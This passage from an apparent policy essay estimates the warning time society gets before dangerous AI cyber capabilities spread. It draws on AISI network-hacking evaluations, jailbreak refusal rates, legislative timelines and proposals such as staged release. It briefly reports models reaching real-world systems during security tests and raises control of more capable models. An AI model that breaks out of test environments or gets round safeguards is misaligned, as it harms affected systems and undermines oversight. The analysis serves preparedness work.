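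*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) classifies such preparations by when they take effect. *Avoidance* makes harmful use harder or riskier, *defence* keeps it from succeeding, and *remedy* limits the damage if it does succeed. For attacks on infrastructure, examples are, respectively, international agreements to prosecute attackers, tools that find and repair software flaws, and backup power for hospitals. Software repairs should be in place before attackers get the capability, while backup power has to work only once an attack succeeds.

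Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people assess the risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results. The response time $R$ therefore includes the time needed to agree on what to do, which can be far longer than the technical work takes. Society took decades to act against smoking, for example, after its harms were widely understood.

### From a small test network to the hardest

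Results on AISI's simulated company networks show how quickly models' cyber skills can improve. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in three of ten attempts.

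AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. This came less than eight months after the first success on the small network. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer".

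The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security staff or AI responders were defending the network. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so the test doesn't show how the models would do against a typical large company. The result is still good evidence of rapid improvement, because an older model failed the same test.

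Zero Energy gave no early sign of this improvement, because OpenAI's models went from failing every time to succeeding every time. Tests that award partial credit can give more notice. On The Last Ones, for example, AISI records how many of the 32 steps a model completes, so it can see progress long before a model completes them all.

AISI also took much longer to publish its result than the one month assumed for evaluation. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and AISI published 89 days later. If open-weight models trail by 6.5 months, one with similar skills would arrive in mid-March 2027, giving organisations that learned of the danger from AISI's announcement three and a half months to prepare. AISI's range of four to seven months gives a date between early January and early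 April. These dates are rough, because open-weight developers may need longer than usual to match such a large jump.

Closed models keep improving during the warning period. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and newer models then beat the projections, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. At 4.7 months per doubling, the best closed models would, by the end of a 5.5-month warning, handle tasks more than twice as long as those defenders had been preparing for.

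### How long responses take

Evaluators can work quickly when they already have suitable tests. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and AISI published cyber results for it in July. Assessments that depend on a company's private data take longer. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks.

Developers can also strengthen safeguards between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests that tried to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, if attempts were independent, Astra would still have a 59% chance of failing to refuse at least one of ten requests. OpenAI also applies stricter limits and closer monitoring to accounts it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder. These measures don't help once an open-weight model has the same skills, because users can remove its safeguards.

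Several developers have safety frameworks, policies that set out in advance what safeguards a model needs once it reaches certain capabilities. These can save time because the company doesn't have to start debating its response after a model crosses a threshold, but it still has to recognise promptly when that happens. METR thought Anthropic's models of July 2026 might have crossed one of the company's warning thresholds, but the public did not learn this until November.

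Organisations that use software can respond fastest, at least in principle. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised them to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But the number of fixes is growing. In November, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, pointed out that the developers of Linux alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Many organisations will struggle to test and install fixes at that rate.

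Legislation is much slower. In June 2026, two members of the US House, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, added a draft to a growing number of AI proposals (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. By 4 December, Congress had passed none of the three serious bills on frontier AI.

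If Congress had passed the SAFE AI Act that day, most of its measures would have taken effect in June 2028, but the Commerce Secretary could have issued emergency halting orders almost immediately. At AISI's February doubling rate, frontier models would handle cyber tasks about 14 times as long by June 2028. The executive branch can also set short deadlines without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

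New safety methods can take even longer than laws. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could train a program by repeatedly choosing the better of two clips of its behaviour. Four years and seven months later, in January 2022, OpenAI made language models trained with human feedback the default for its paying customers. ChatGPT brought the method to the general public that November, five years and five months after the 2017 result, which is also how long the transformer took.

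Part of this delay came from waiting for language models good enough to benefit from human feedback. Training on that feedback also made the models more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it. A safety method that only adds costs could take longer to spread.

| Response | Approximate time | Result with a 5.5-month warning |
|---|---|---|
| Installing an existing security fix | Hours to days | Over 5 months early |
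| Hiring safety auditors by government order | 1 month | 4.5 months early |
| Building a new safeguard | 3 months (assumed) | 2.5 months early |
| Most measures in the SAFE AI Act | 18 months after passage | 12.5 months late |
| Bringing a new safety method into use, as with human feedback | 4 years 7 months | Over 4 years late |

Safety researchers therefore have to begin when the insight behind a dangerous capability appears, or earlier, rather than wait for the capability itself to appear at the frontier. They also have to accept that some of their work will address dangers that never arise.

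### When the follower lag gives no warning

The calculation assumes that a capability does no harm while only its first developer has it. If the leader's model is dangerous, the follower lag gives no warning. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means, and this did not depend on a rival copying anything.

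Companies can also use a model internally for months before releasing it. If the model is dangerous even during internal use, safeguards must work from the day staff first run it. $L$ is then zero, so the margin is negative unless someone predicts the danger beforehand. The only useful preparations in that case are forecasts from earlier models, tests during training and controls already in place. Lawfare, a website about national security and law, criticises rules based on a model's release because some of the most serious risks may come from use inside companies.

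Toner doesn't claim that adaptation buffers solve this problem. People have often adapted to the misuse of powerful tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues add that developers may be unable to use a model for defence if they can't control it. Even if the first developer of such a model never deploys it, falling costs would eventually let someone else build one.

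Malicious users can also get a capability before any open-weight model has it. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks partly to cheap open models and partly to illegal resellers of access to AI services. Model parameters can also leak. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's first Llama model appeared online a week after the company offered it to approved researchers. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

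Even a long buffer may not be enough if defenders can't use it well. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A faulty defensive tool can shut down the system it is meant to protect, whereas a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm. Defenders may therefore need a better model than the attackers have, and time to test it.

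### Proposals to lengthen the warning

Governments and companies can lengthen the warning by detecting capabilities earlier or by delaying their spread. Early reporting to governments allows earlier detection without requiring developers to delay any product or paper. If a developer let officials test a model three months before release, and the tests took a month, the warning time would rise from 5.5 months to 8.5.

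Pilz and colleagues recommend formal arrangements for sharing such information. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Unlike a system based on release dates, these tests could also give warning of hazards in the leader's own models. The main drawback is that companies would have to trust officials with valuable secrets. Officials also need to decide whom to tell, since a warning to every defender could alert attackers too.

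Warning the government early doesn't guarantee a quick fix. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new findings about cryptography, the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade standards. Officials can issue such advice within days, but replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and government systems takes years.

In a **staged release**, a developer gives a model to selected users before the general public. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this because it gives society more time to adapt. Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way. How much a staged release delays open-weight copies depends on how much their developers learn from the public release. If each month of waiting held them back by half a month, a three-month stage would add a month and a half to the warning. Even if it did not hold them back at all, the selected users could spend three months using the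 model to fix flaws while attackers couldn't easily use it.

The disadvantage is that the company chooses who gets this help. Large software companies are likely to be included, while small hospitals and volunteers who maintain widely used software may have to wait. Outside scientists also have to wait before they can check the company's claims. Open-weight developers could also stage their releases by offering a hosted version before publishing the parameters. In July 2026 AISI was waiting for the parameters of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had said it would publish at the end of the month. Evaluators could use such an interval to test a model while its developer can still decide not to publish the parameters.

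Whether governments should restrict access for longer is more controversial. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, expect restrictions on some capabilities to become increasingly necessary. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* stresses the drawbacks, pointing out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons needed enriched uranium, a scarce physical material. AI has no equally lasting bottleneck, because the computation needed for a given capability falls each year.

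Restrictions also block good uses. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing knowledge about viruses from a model, which could hinder terrorists but also students and medical researchers. AISI relies on open-weight models for some of its own safety research, and organisations can run them without sending private data to a supplier. Toner's compromise is to accept short delays and use them to prepare. This seems more realistic than trying to prevent access forever, but it would be less convincing for a capability that we have no good defence against.

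**Delayed publication** is probably less useful. Ben Cottier estimates that withholding a model's training settings would barely delay a rich competitor, while keeping an insight completely secret might gain several months. But outside safety researchers, who need to start as early as possible, would lose those months too. Most people also first learn of an insight when it is published, so a six-month delay would give them six months' less warning of the capability gains that follow. Developers could reduce this loss by telling governments and trusted safety researchers first.

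Agreed capability limits would slow progress at the frontier itself. The SAFE AI Act would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that laboratories agree on limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring capability by pretraining loss, or how well a model predicts text, but that measure would barely have registered the gains from reasoning models. A workable limit would need a broader set of tests, including some that developers can't see in advance.

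Limits on the leaders alone would also reduce their lead. If open-weight developers were 6.5 months behind and kept improving at the same pace, they would catch up 6.5 months after the leaders stopped. The leaders would then no longer have better models to use for defence, and developers outside the agreement would build the most capable models. Pilz and colleagues think a joint pause is likely to be effective only while few groups have the dangerous capability. Companies would therefore have to negotiate most of an agreement before that capability appeared, with less evidence that they needed one.
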